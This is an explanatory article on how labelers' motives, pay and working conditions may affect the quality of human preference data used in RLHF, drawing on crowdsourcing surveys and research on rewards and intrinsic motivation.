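# Labeler motivation and the quality of human feedback for AI training: payment, interest and response biases

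## What is labeler motivation, and why might it matter for AI training?

Labeler motivation is a person's reasons for judging the data or model outputs that developers use to train an AI system. A labeler (many papers say "annotator") might compare two chatbot answers and record which is better. Most labelers for the best-known models do this work for a living. Researchers sometimes label examples for a model they are building, and they presumably want the labels to be good regardless of pay. Psychologists and economists have long argued over whether such differences in motive change the quality of work. The question matters for AI training because developers use these judgments to define what a good answer is.

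In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward model, a second model fitted to human judgments. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and AI-generated text has replaced human writing in much of the rest. The people who supply human preferences still matter, however. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised in November 2026, reports that the leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic comparisons find AI-generated preferences about as good as human ones.

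### How a judgment becomes training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The procedure is still the standard way to explain RLHF. First, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, between four and nine in OpenAI's case.

Next a labeler ranks the answers from best to worst. One task in OpenAI's labeling interface asked for a summary of a news article, and the model had produced five short texts about parrots. According to one, parrots can understand numbers up to six. According to another, green-winged parrots can tell apart two nearly identical noises, and according to a third, parrots see the world differently from people. To rank these properly, the labeler has to read the article and check which summary matches it. The labeler also scores each summary from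 1 to 7 and answers a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gives harmful advice.

Careless answers can enter the data unnoticed at this step, because the stored ranking looks the same whether the labeler read the article or dragged the summaries into place after a glance at their first lines. One careless ranking can also produce many preference labels (records of which of two outputs a labeler judged better). OpenAI split each ranking of K answers into all K(K − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a ranking of five summaries yields ten labels and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six.

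The reward model comes third. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. Training fits these numbers to the labels on the assumption that the chance of a labeler preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each summary a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring one an 88% chance. Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose the reward model gives the faithful parrot summary a two-point lead. A label favoring that summary causes only a small correction, since the prediction was nearly right, while a label against it pushes the scores the other way about seven times as hard (0.88 against 0.12). Other labels may outweigh the mistake, but the formula doesn't account for whether a surprising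 choice was thoughtful or lazy.

In the last step, the original model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model to produce higher-scoring answers. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this step. Any labeler habit that the reward model learned therefore influences training without a person looking at each answer.

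Developers have expected some carelessness from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) hired contractors to compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors typically spent three to five seconds on each pair and compared hundreds or thousands of pairs. The researchers built a 10% chance of a random answer into their reward model, which is sensible for errors that fall evenly on both sides but does much less to correct for a labeler who errs in the same direction every time.

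### Careless answers with a pattern

Survey researchers use the term "response bias" for a systematic pattern in answers that does not come from the content being judged, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes. Satisficing means giving an answer that is good enough to move on instead of working out the best one. Straightlining, a form of satisficing, means choosing the same response option repeatedly, regardless of the content.

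Suppose a labeler always picks the left-hand answer. If the software shuffles the two answers, about half of this labeler's choices will match a careful judge's by luck. The habit then adds noise, which makes the preference labels less informative but doesn't bias them toward either kind of answer. But if the software always puts the newer model's answer on the left, the labeler will choose the newer model every time.

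Satisficing can also be harder to spot than that, as when a labeler favors a confident answer without checking its facts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people judging language models favored assertive answers over factual ones, because they could not easily check the facts without outside help. A labeler in a hurry has an incentive to judge the same way, since checking facts takes longer than noticing a confident tone. A conscientious labeler without a search engine may also do so.

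It is hard to say in general how much a minority of unreliable labelers matters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent labelers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for nearly a fifth of prompts. However, people can be inconsistent for many reasons besides weak motivation.

### Kinds of motive

Intrinsic motivation means doing a task because it is interesting or satisfying in itself. Extrinsic motivation means doing it for a separate outcome, such as earning money, gaining a good reputation or avoiding a penalty.

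Crowdsourcing researchers often start with extrinsic motivation and assume that a worker maximizes payment minus the cost of effort, as *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) explains. If every completed item earns the same payment p, and effort e costs the worker c(e), then the worker maximizes p − c(e). Because p is fixed, the worker can do better on each item only by trying less, so the model predicts that workers will do the least work that will pass.

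A worker who also cares about the quality of the answer maximizes p + v·q(e) − c(e), where p is the payment, v is the value the worker puts on quality, q(e) is the quality that effort e produces, and c(e) is the burden of that effort. Some effort then becomes worthwhile even without extra pay. The value v could come from enjoyment, pride or a belief that the project is important. A bonus for accuracy would add a similar term.

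Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1970s, arranges motives along a continuum according to how far people experience them as their own. The continuum starts with external pressure, where the labeler works because the platform will otherwise withhold payment. Self-imposed pressure comes next, as when a labeler would feel guilty about submitting a sloppy batch. It is followed by identification with a goal, where the labeler thinks the project matters and accepts labeling as a means to it. The next stage is integration, where the goal becomes part of the person's sense of who they are. The continuum ends with interest in the task itself.

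Only the last motive, interest, is strictly intrinsic. Identification is extrinsic because the labeler is working for something beyond the labeling. But Deci and Ryan group it with interest as a self-directed motive, and they expect both to sustain effort better than pressure does. Wanting the project to succeed and enjoying labeling are therefore different states that may have similar effects. For example, a researcher who wants the project to succeed may be bored by the four-hundredth summary and still read the article it summarizes.

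Writers on AI feedback tend not to distinguish interest in a task from identification with its purpose. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) advises developers to appeal to labelers' intrinsic motivation by telling them how much they contribute to alignment research, but Deci and Ryan's continuum would class this as an appeal to identification. Some labelers interviewed for *A Labeling Task Design for Supporting Algorithmic Needs* (2022) may have had both motives, since they took part out of curiosity about AI but also wanted to know how they could contribute to its development.

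A person's motive can also change during a session. Someone may start out curious and end up impatient to finish. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for this sort of drift, on the grounds that most earlier work on labeler bias dealt with relatively stable traits rather than changes within one person during the work.

### The claim and its three links

The idea that motivation might shape RLHF data comes from Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023), who raise it briefly in a list of problems with feedback from real people in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*. They write that crowdworkers, whom developers recruit through open online platforms and usually pay per small task, work mainly for money, while researchers who label examples for their own model may be intrinsically motivated to give the best feedback they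 can. They cite a study of employees by Kuvaas and colleagues to support the claim that intrinsic motivation leads to higher performance than extrinsic motivation, which can even have adverse outcomes. They conclude that motivation can aggravate or weaken response biases such as straightlining.

This hypothesis had little evidence behind it, as its proposers acknowledged. They knew of no RLHF research that directly addressed how motivation affects label quality or that measured response bias. The closest evidence they found was an experiment in which people taught a learning agent. Those who advised the agent on what to do stayed with the task longer, and gave more and better feedback, than those who only graded what it had done. That experiment compared forms of feedback, not people's reasons for taking part.

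Two years later, Beck, one of the five authors, wrote in a doctoral dissertation that straightlining was still underexplored in research on labeling and that researchers lacked systematic comparisons between kinds of labeler (*Improving Annotation Quality*, 2025).

Most of the argument's support therefore comes from ordinary workplaces and surveys. It also bundles together three propositions, any of which could be false while the others hold:

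1. Researchers and crowdworkers differ in motive. This sounds obvious, but the evidence does not all point one way. *Role of Intrinsic Motivation in User Interface Design to Enhance Worker Performance* (2020) cites earlier work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in which enjoyment, autonomy and the use of one's skills outweighed money. And a researcher may label with one eye on a publication deadline, which is as extrinsic a motive as a wage.

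2. A labeler's motive changes the quality of the labels. It may not, if people are already doing as well as the task allows. No amount of caring will let someone judge a medical answer they do not understand.

3. A labeler's motive changes response bias. A bored labeler could make more mistakes without making them in any pattern, which would lower quality and leave bias alone. A keen one could be biased because of the motive: a researcher who hopes the new model will win may lean toward answers that look like its work.

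The third proposition is too vague to test, since "aggravate or weaken" covers every result except no effect. It most naturally means that people who label only for the payment will straightline more than people who care about the outcome.

### What else differs between a researcher and a crowdworker

If researchers' labels do turn out better, motivation is only one possible explanation, because pay, skill and knowledge of the task usually vary along with it.

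Payment is especially easy to confuse with motive. Researchers who label data are also paid for it in a sense, since they draw salaries, and contractors may enjoy the work. Ouyang and colleagues sent a voluntary, anonymous survey to their team of about forty labelers, and nineteen replied. Overall, they said they enjoyed the task and thought the pay was fair, though some found the work repetitive. Labelers who were happy with the job may have been more likely to reply, and enjoying a task doesn't prove that someone does it well. But the replies are enough to show that we can't infer a labeler's motive just from the fact that they are paid.

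Skill is the ability to tell a good answer from a bad one, for instance by finding the faulty line in a piece of code. Task knowledge is narrower. It is knowing what a particular project counts as good, which the people who wrote the instructions already know. At OpenAI, researchers wrote the instructions, answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, and chose labelers partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff at 75%. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classes this as "extension", in which labelers apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers could label themselves. If a good label is by definition the one a researcher would have given, researchers will do better than crowdworkers even if both groups are equally motivated.

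Agreement among labelers is not a reliable measure of feedback quality either. Two people who always pick the left-hand answer will agree every time if they see the answers in the same positions.

A clean test would keep pay, skill and instructions the same and change only the reason for working, perhaps by telling a random half of the labelers what their work is for. Such a test isn't possible for the comparison Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues had in mind, because an experimenter cannot randomly choose who built the model.

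## Who gives feedback to AI systems, and what moves them?

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues contrasted crowdworkers, who want the money, with researchers, who want the model to work. Many people who give feedback today belong to neither group. They include contractors paid $15 an hour, lawyers paid $400 an hour, and unpaid users who vote on chatbot answers.

### What the work pays

Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk earn a piece rate, a fixed payment for each completed task. Clients post batches of small tasks, often at a few cents each, and can reject finished work without paying for it. Clients on Prolific, a British platform, base payment on how long they expect a task to take. In spring 2023 Prolific required at least $8 an hour and recommended $12, according to Wallace, Massachi and colleagues in *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions*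 (2025).

Other labelers earn an hourly wage from contracting firms that supply large technology companies. The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 for the union's 2025 report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. At the median wage, someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones would average just under $12 an hour.

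Expert marketplaces pay much more. They recruit professionals to teach and grade models in their own fields, usually as independent contractors paid by the hour. Mercor, one such marketplace, was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in August 2026, or about $133 each per day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That October, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The same article reports that experts now make up 30% of Prolific's participants, so crowdwork and expert work now partly overlap.

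Less specialized work can also pay well. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, an undated job listing, offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. AITraining.jobs' job board, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, put the median advertised rate across 49 platforms at $50 on December 5, 2026. But rates for similar work vary widely. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 an hour at one platform and $24 at another. These are all advertised rates, and they don't show how many hours of work anyone gets.

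Some people give feedback without being paid separately for it. A company's employees may rate answers as part of a salaried job, volunteers contribute to open datasets, and users press a thumbs-up button or vote for the better of two answers. Unpaid feedback may not come from intrinsic motivation. A user may vote out of curiosity, or may click on the shorter answer to get back to work.

### Why crowdworkers say they do it

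Nicolas Kaufmann, Schulze and Veit (2011), in *More than fun and money*, asked Mechanical Turk workers three questions about each of thirteen possible motives. Across 431 usable responses, payment scored highest, averaging 3.0 on a scale from about −0.8 to 4.0. Freedom in how to do a task and the chance to use a variety of skills came next, at 2.4 each. Learning skills that might be useful later scored 2.2, and passing the time scored 2.1.

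The scale is odd because the researchers corrected the scores for response bias to make the countries comparable. Indian workers had rated almost every motive one to two points higher than American workers did, which the researchers attributed to a general tendency to agree.

They then excluded the payment result. They thought it remarkable that payment scored so high when the work paid so little; an earlier study had found that the median worker would accept $1.38 an hour. They also cited an experiment suggesting that people adjust their answers about money to sound more acceptable. Among the remaining motives, they concluded that intrinsic ones seemed to dominate extrinsic ones.

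This comparison isn't a convincing way to rank intrinsic and extrinsic motives, because it leaves out the highest-scoring extrinsic motive, which makes it much easier for the intrinsic ones to come out ahead. Workers might also overstate or understate how much the money matters, since they could feel greedy for stressing it or naive for admitting they enjoy a task that pays three cents.

Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues (2014), in *Being A Turker*, objected to this treatment of workers' answers. They argued that low pay doesn't show that people are working for some other reason, because the work may simply be a low-paid job. One of the researchers spent more than 200 hours over seven months reading Turker Nation, a forum where Mechanical Turk workers talk to each other, instead of running a survey. The researchers concluded that money was the main reason its members worked and that fun and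 learning were "side benefits".

One thread on the forum was about whether people did tasks because they liked them, regardless of pay. In a typical reply, one member said they enjoyed some of the tasks and learned "an incredible amount" from them, but did them for the cash. Some members would accept slightly lower pay for a more enjoyable task. Another objected that working for fun encouraged clients to pay badly.

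The forum also helps explain why people accept such wages. One member worked on Mechanical Turk in the evenings because their employer had cut salaries, and would have preferred the old salary. Another couldn't cover the rent and was afraid of losing the internet connection they needed for the work. Members who compared their earnings for 2012 reported anything from about $50 to about $15,000, which is roughly what a full-time job at the federal minimum wage would have paid.

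The survey and the forum probably reached different people. The forum, Turker Nation, attracted mostly American workers who cared enough about the job to discuss it, and people who did only a few tasks now and then had little reason to join. Some crowdworkers depend on the income, while others work to pass the time. In the survey, those who worked to pass the time tended to have higher household incomes and to spend fewer hours on the site. People who worked long hours scored higher on most other motives, including using varied skills and hoping to impress future employers.

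The survey may also overstate how interested the average worker was. Kaufmann, Schulze and Veit excluded 218 people, about a third of those who completed the questionnaire, because they got at least one test question wrong. This was sensible, since their answers about motives would have been worthless, but people who rush through a questionnaire for 30 cents are presumably among the workers who care least about anything other than pay.

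The forum's members worked for money but still cared about quality. They generally frowned on cheating, and one admitted that a client had been right to reject a task done without enough attention. But their standards depended partly on how clients treated them, and they saw no shame in workers cheating a client that paid an insulting amount.

Reputation was another extrinsic motive on the forum, besides pay. One member took on tagging and rating tasks that another member estimated paid about a dollar an hour, partly because they raised the number of tasks on the member's record, and workers needed a long record to qualify for better jobs. The member did these tasks "zoned out" with the television on and had never had one rejected. This is close to the worst case for AI training, because the labeler isn't paying attention and the work still passes every check.

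### Trading interest against pay

Wallace and colleagues had people choose among their motives rather than rate each one separately, which would have let them say that everything matters. They run Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer science professors that anyone can edit. In spring 2023 they studied 115 crowdworkers from Prolific, whom they paid $8, $12 or $16 an hour, and the site's ordinary unpaid visitors, who were editing it at the same time. The task was to find and correct facts rather than to judge AI answers, but the study compares paid and unpaid data work unusually directly.

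People from both groups could take an optional survey that used a discrete choice experiment. Participants in such experiments choose between pairs of hypothetical tasks that differ in several ways at once, such as pay, length and difficulty, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Each participant made twenty choices. Wallace and colleagues had 121 participants after removing incomplete and careless responses, including ten from people who gave the same answer to every question in a set of ratings.

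Each version of a feature received a score for how attractive it made a task. The scores make it possible to put a price on the features. For unpaid contributors, cutting a task from 30 minutes to 15 raised its score by 4.5 points, while lowering the pay from $12 to $8 an hour reduced it by 3.8. The shorter task was therefore worth

(4.5 / 3.8) × $4 ≈ $4.74 an hour

to them. For paid crowdworkers the same change was worth $3.35, because money had more influence on their choices.

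The groups differed more in how much they valued interesting work. If a task paid $16 an hour and looked boring, making it interesting would have compensated paid crowdworkers for a cut of $3.23 an hour and unpaid contributors for losing the entire $16. Both groups still preferred more money to less.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the overall importance of each feature, measured by the gap between its most and least attractive versions. Pay was 70% more important than the perception of the task for paid crowdworkers, and 40% less important for unpaid contributors. But "perception" covered whether a task looked interesting, might help others or might be unethical, so a high score could reflect enjoyment, a sense of purpose or a refusal to do something wrong.

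The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody lost $16 by picking the interesting task. People may be more willing to give up hypothetical pay than real pay. The survey did offer a real reward, a one-in-four chance of a $25 gift card. That may have put off the visitors who cared least about money, or at least failed to attract them.

Wallace and colleagues checked the edits by hand and found that 96% of the unpaid edits were correct, compared with 76% of the paid ones. Both groups named the right university 98% of the time, but the unpaid contributors were more accurate on facts that took more effort or knowledge. They gave the correct year a professor joined the university 94% of the time, compared with 50% for paid crowdworkers.

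Motivation may not be the only reason the unpaid contributors did better, because they also knew more. They rated their knowledge of computer science at 3.8 out of 5, while the three groups of paid crowdworkers averaged between 2.4 and 2.9. The unpaid contributors could also edit whatever they liked, including facts they already knew, whereas the crowdworkers had to find a missing professor and fill in a whole row. Some of the crowdworkers' mistakes, such as copying the wrong year from a professor's web page, look like a lack of effort, but others, such as confusing artificial intelligence with machine learning, look like a lack of knowledge.

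Comparing the paid crowdworkers with one another avoids some of these problems, since they all had the same job. Those who made only correct edits gave less weight to pay in the choice experiment, and more to whether a task was interesting or helpful, than those who made mistakes. This fits the hypothesis that motivation matters, but the groups were small, and Wallace and colleagues point out that people who know a subject may be both more accurate and more interested in it.

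In written answers about why they worked on paid platforms, 31% of the crowdworkers paid $8 an hour gave an intrinsic reason, compared with 7% of those paid $16. The better-paid task may have attracted people who needed the money more, since half of the $16 group used their earnings for bills and expenses, compared with 18% of the $8 group. The difference in their answers therefore doesn't show that higher pay reduced their interest.

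### What researchers get out of it

Like researchers who label data for their own model, many of Drafty's unpaid contributors belong to the community that uses the result. But the researchers may also be working toward a publication, which can lead to a job or a grant.

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, gave people a choice between that kind of reward and money. INCLUDE-2.0 is a test of how well language models know facts about particular regions, with questions in 91 languages. Contributors who supplied new exam questions could take either money or co-authorship of the paper. For up to 2,000 questions with answers, the payment was

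P = N × (r + b) × m

where N is the number of questions, r is a basic rate that rises from $0.50 to $0.70 as N grows, b is a bonus of $0.05 for exams that need manual extraction, and m adds 5% or 10% depending on how many subjects the questions cover. A contributor who extracted 1,000 questions by hand in three or more subjects would earn 1,000 × ($0.65 + $0.05) × 1.10 = $770. Anyone who supplied the same batch for co-authorship gave up $770 to have their name on the paper.

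People could have had good reasons to choose co-authorship over money that have little to do with careers. The team found contributors through Masakhane and SomosNLP, communities that work on language technology for African languages and Spanish, and some may have wanted AI companies to take their language seriously. The choice doesn't show whether someone wants recognition, believes in the project or both. The contributors were also collecting questions, which is different from judging answers. Still, the scheme shows that the team expected people to contribute in exchange for authorship instead of money.

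Authorship may not reward careful labeling any more reliably than payment per label does. Reviewers can seldom check individual labels, so a researcher who wants a publication needs only to make the data good enough to pass review. Wanting the model to work is a stronger reason to be careful, but researchers presumably differ in how much they want that.

### Bad conditions are not the same as low motivation

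Paid labelers often work under conditions that would make anyone's labels worse. Even a conscientious labeler has to guess when given three minutes to check an answer that needs ten. In the Communications Workers of America survey, more than half of the workers who had a target time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. People with grievances may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, so these percentages may not hold for the whole workforce.

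The way clients judge the work can also distort it. Members of Turker Nation were wary of tasks graded by "majority rules", where a worker gets paid only for giving the same answer as most other workers. This may be reasonable for factual questions, but on matters of taste, such as which of two poems is better, it encourages people to predict the popular answer because they risk losing pay if they give their own.

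When a client rejects a Mechanical Turk worker's task, the worker loses the payment and their approval rating falls. Workers with a rating below about 90% lose access to better-paid work. Clients can also block workers, and Amazon may suspend an account that collects too many blocks. One forum member received a one-cent bonus with a note accusing them of scamming, was blocked the next day, and had no idea what they had done wrong. The union's report also lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among data workers' problems.

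High pay doesn't remove this insecurity. Mercor warns in its generalist listing that projects can end early depending on "needs and performance". Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professionals earning $150 an hour or more as expendable, and notes that many took the work after layoffs or because they couldn't find enough work in their own field.

These conditions are separate from the payment itself. A contracting firm could keep the wage at $15 and double the time allowed for each task, or pay for waiting time and keep the tight deadlines. Researchers can usually take as long as they need and ask a colleague what the instructions mean. If contractors produce worse labels than researchers, the reason may be that they had less time and less information.

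### How far the contrast holds

Payment is the main motive for crowdworkers, but many also report interest, learning or a wish to help. Payment came first in Kaufmann, Schulze and Veit's survey, on Turker Nation and in the choices of Drafty's paid workers. Contractors and marketplace experts probably have a similar mixture of motives, since many of them need the income, but a lawyer earning $400 an hour can more easily turn down dull work than someone who is behind on the rent.

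There is less evidence about what motivates researchers. Drafty has had unpaid contributors, which suggests that people who use a dataset will work on it for reasons other than money. This is probably true of many researchers too, but a researcher's career may also depend on the project, which is rarely the case for crowdworkers.

People's reasons for taking a job can also differ from their reasons for doing it carefully, and most of these studies asked why people took the job. Someone may log on only to pay the electricity bill and then check every fact out of pride. Knowing that a labeler came for the money is therefore less useful for predicting how careful they will be than it seems.

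## Can payment make people perform worse?

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues suggested that extrinsic motivation can do harm. If so, a developer could spend money on incentives and get worse labels. Rewards do sometimes backfire, but only some of the reasons apply to people who label data for a living.

### Paying people for something they enjoy

In the 1960s, most experimental psychologists expected people to do more of an activity when rewarded and to return to their old level once the rewards stopped. Edward Deci, then a doctoral student, suspected that people might end up doing less than before. He published three small experiments on this in 1971 as *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes how he ran them.

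In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates came to three sessions and worked on Soma, a puzzle in which people fit blocks together to match pictured shapes. Halfway through each session, the experimenter made an excuse and left the room for eight minutes. Participants could keep working on the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else, and an observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. In the second session, Deci offered one group $1 for each puzzle they solved. In the third, he told them there wasn't enough money to pay them again.

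The group that had earned money spent much less time on puzzles during the break in the third session than in the first. The group that was never paid also lost some enthusiasm, but not as much. Researchers now use the term "crowding out" for this effect, in which an external reward or control reduces intrinsic motivation.

Deci then tried the idea in a real workplace, a college newspaper where eight students wrote headlines in two teams of four. He paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks and then told them the money had run out. The unpaid team kept getting faster. The paid team hardly sped up after the payments ended, and tended to miss more work.

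The third experiment repeated the puzzle sessions with praise instead of money. The experimenter told people who solved a puzzle that many others had failed to finish it, and told people who got stuck that the puzzle was very hard and they had been making good progress. People who received praise stayed interested in the puzzles, while people who received none lost some interest.

These experiments are weak by modern standards. Ryan and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Deci's theory, call the first one "quite statistically underpowered", meaning it had too few participants to give a reliable answer. Its main result was only marginally significant. In the newspaper study, Deci compared only two teams, so any difference between the two groups of friends or their schedules could have produced the result. He also treated speed as a sign of interest, which would be a poor assumption in labeling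 because the fastest workers may not be reading what they label.

It is also hard to tell a loss of interest from annoyance. Someone who earned several dollars from puzzles on Tuesday, then heard on Thursday that the payments had ended, might have picked up a magazine out of irritation. Four years after Deci's experiments appeared, Calder (1975) discussed methodological problems with them in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*.

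Deci measured what people did after the payments stopped, which is the most important limit on applying his result to labeling. Ryan and colleagues stress that he made no claim about whether rewards work while people are receiving them. Labelers are usually still being paid when they make their judgments. Deci's result would be more relevant to a volunteer project that starts paying its contributors, runs out of money and then needs them to continue for free.

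### Why a reward might reduce interest

One explanation is self-perception: people infer their own motives partly by observing what they do, as an outsider would. A student who solves puzzles without pay will probably conclude that they like puzzles. A student who gets $1 for each puzzle can also explain their behavior by the money, so they may give less weight to enjoyment. When the payment stops, the student loses the reason they had settled on. Psychologists call this overjustification because the student has more reasons to solve the puzzles than are necessary.

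Deci's explanation relied more on autonomy. The psychologist Richard de Charms had distinguished between people who feel they are the origin of their own actions and people who feel like pawns. On this view, a payment for each puzzle reduces interest because it makes people feel that someone else is in control. Praise can make people feel competent without making them feel controlled, which fits the result of Deci's third experiment.

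If the self-perception explanation is right, payment should do little damage to crowdworkers who signed up for the money, because they already know why they are labeling and have no other motive for payment to displace. If the autonomy explanation is right, a countdown timer or the threat of rejection could make even well-paid labelers lose interest.

Self-perception can also increase interest in a task. In *Pay Enough* (1998), the economists Gneezy and Rustichini review the early experiments and note that people who were paid too little for a dull task became more interested in it. A common explanation is that people find it uncomfortable to do something boring for almost nothing, and ease the discomfort by deciding that it isn't so boring. This may also be why some of the workers on very low pay in Kaufmann, Schulze and Veit's survey of Mechanical Turk reported a good deal of intrinsic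 motivation.

### The argument over a hundred experiments

By the end of the twentieth century, psychologists had run more than a hundred experiments on rewards and interest, but they disagreed about what the results showed. Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined about a hundred of the experiments in a 1994 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. When other psychologists objected, Cameron and Pierce replied in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996) that rewards did harm only under "a highly restricted set of conditions" that teachers and employers could easily avoid. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), Deci, Koestner and Ryan called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed and argued that their own 1999 meta-analysis had shown its conclusions to be wrong.

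Both sides accept that the type of reward matters, so they disagree less than it seems. Those who defended rewards later looked at interesting and dull tasks separately. They found that rewarding people for a dull task made them more likely to choose it afterward. Praise helped on interesting tasks. Rewards for interesting tasks did harm when they were tangible, such as money, known in advance, and only loosely tied to how well people did.

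Labelers nearly always get a tangible reward that they know about in advance, so the effect of payment depends largely on whether they find the work interesting. Comparing two poems for the first time might be interesting, but checking hundreds of nearly identical product descriptions probably isn't, so payment would have little or no interest to reduce.

The research is less clear on whether a flat payment or a payment for results is riskier. Defenders of rewards found that payment closely linked to performance left interest unchanged or raised it. But Gneezy and Rustichini read the earlier experiments as showing that payment reduced interest when it depended on performance and did no harm when it was fixed. A developer could therefore cite this research to support either an hourly wage or a bonus for accuracy.

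Average effects may also hide differences between people. The economist David Huffman reports that in an experiment on performance pay, a minority of workers said the incentive increased their motivation, the opposite of crowding out. The effect of a payment scheme could therefore depend on who is working under it.

Even if researchers agreed about these experiments, the main question about labeling would remain open, because most of the experiments measured whether people chose the task in their free time or said they liked it. Gneezy and Rustichini complained that researchers had given very little attention to how well people performed. They found a partial exception, a 1971 experiment in which teenagers who were promised a tour of a university psychology department did worse on a set of tasks than teenagers who weren't, although Gneezy and Rustichini describe the reward as only "presumably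 positive".

The experiments were also short. Behaviorist critics pointed out that most participants received only one reward, and that long-run effects would appear only after repeated rewards. Someone who labels for a living gets paid for thousands of tasks, and might stop noticing the payments or come to see the work only as a way to earn money.

### When a small payment is worse than none

Gneezy and Rustichini avoided the problem of measuring interest by measuring performance while payments were in effect. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university admissions test. They chose questions that required reasoning and calculation instead of general knowledge, so that scores would depend mostly on effort.

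Every student received 60 new Israeli shekels, about $17, for taking part. The researchers divided the students into four groups of 40. One group got nothing more. The others received an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels (roughly 3, 29 or 86 cents) for each correct answer.

The two groups with the larger payments did best, with almost identical average scores. The group with the smallest payment did worst, and significantly worse than the group that earned nothing extra. The blog Decision Science News reports a median of 24 correct answers for students paid 0.1 shekels an answer and 37 for those paid 1 shekel, with the median for the group that earned nothing extra in between.

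Gneezy and Rustichini also studied pairs of high-school students who collected money for charity door to door. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, the version of the paper published in 2000, they concluded that people who are offered money perform better when the offer is larger, but that a small offer can lead to worse performance than no offer.

They suggested that an offer of money changes how people understand the situation. Students who accepted only the fixed $17 may have felt they owed the experimenters a decent effort. Students offered an extra 3 cents an answer could judge whether each question was worth the effort for that amount, and most weren't. Even a perfect score would have added only $1.43 to their $17.

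This is the positive result that most resembles paid labeling, because the researchers measured the quality of work as people did it. Both groups received the same fixed fee, and the group that also received a trivial bonus for each answer did worse. The closest match in AI training would be a contracting firm that pays $15 an hour and then adds a cent for every label that passes a check. The result is not evidence that labelers would be more careful without their wage.

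The result is also less relevant to crowdworkers whose only pay is a few cents per task. They already see the work as a matter of money, so a low rate can't change that view. A more useful comparison for them is between the groups that Gneezy and Rustichini paid for each answer. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 1 shekel increased scores considerably, but raising it again to 3 shekels had no effect.

People who set pay may not realize that it can make performance worse. The researchers asked another 53 students to play the employer. Each would receive 1 shekel for every question a test-taker got right, and had to decide whether to pass 0.1 shekels of it on to that person. The vast majority thought the payment would improve the test-taker's performance and were willing to give up a tenth of their earnings for it, although this incentive made people do worse.

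Students who were paid the same rate also differed widely. Among those who earned 1 shekel an answer, the student at the 25th percentile got 28 questions right and the student at the 75th percentile got 41. This gap of 13 is as large as the biggest difference between any two groups' medians. If labelers vary as much, a developer could gain as much by choosing them well as by finding the right rate of pay.

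### The study behind the claim about RLHF

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cited surveys of employees in ordinary jobs rather than relying on any of these experiments. Kuvaas, Buch and colleagues (2017) reported the surveys in *Do intrinsic and extrinsic motivation relate differently to employee outcomes?* Two of their three studies were cross-sectional, meaning they measured everything at one time, and the third followed the same people over time.

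As expected, intrinsic motivation was associated with better outcomes, including higher performance ratings from supervisors, more commitment to the employer and less burnout. Extrinsic motivation was associated with worse outcomes or unrelated to them. In all three studies, people with more of one kind of motivation tended to have less of the other, although the correlation was moderate.

According to an article by BI Norwegian Business School (2018), where Kuvaas is a professor, managers at a chain of gas stations rated the work of 552 employees, giving better ratings to those who were intrinsically motivated and worse ratings to those who were extrinsically motivated. The researchers also surveyed more than 4,500 people in the finance industry at two points in time. The more extrinsically motivated employees were less loyal, thought more about leaving, and reported more burnout and more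 conflict between work and family.

Kuvaas concluded from this that managers should maximize intrinsic motivation and minimize extrinsic motivation. He told the school that encouraging extrinsic motivation damages both employees and organizations. But the studies show only a correlation between motives and outcomes, which could have several explanations.

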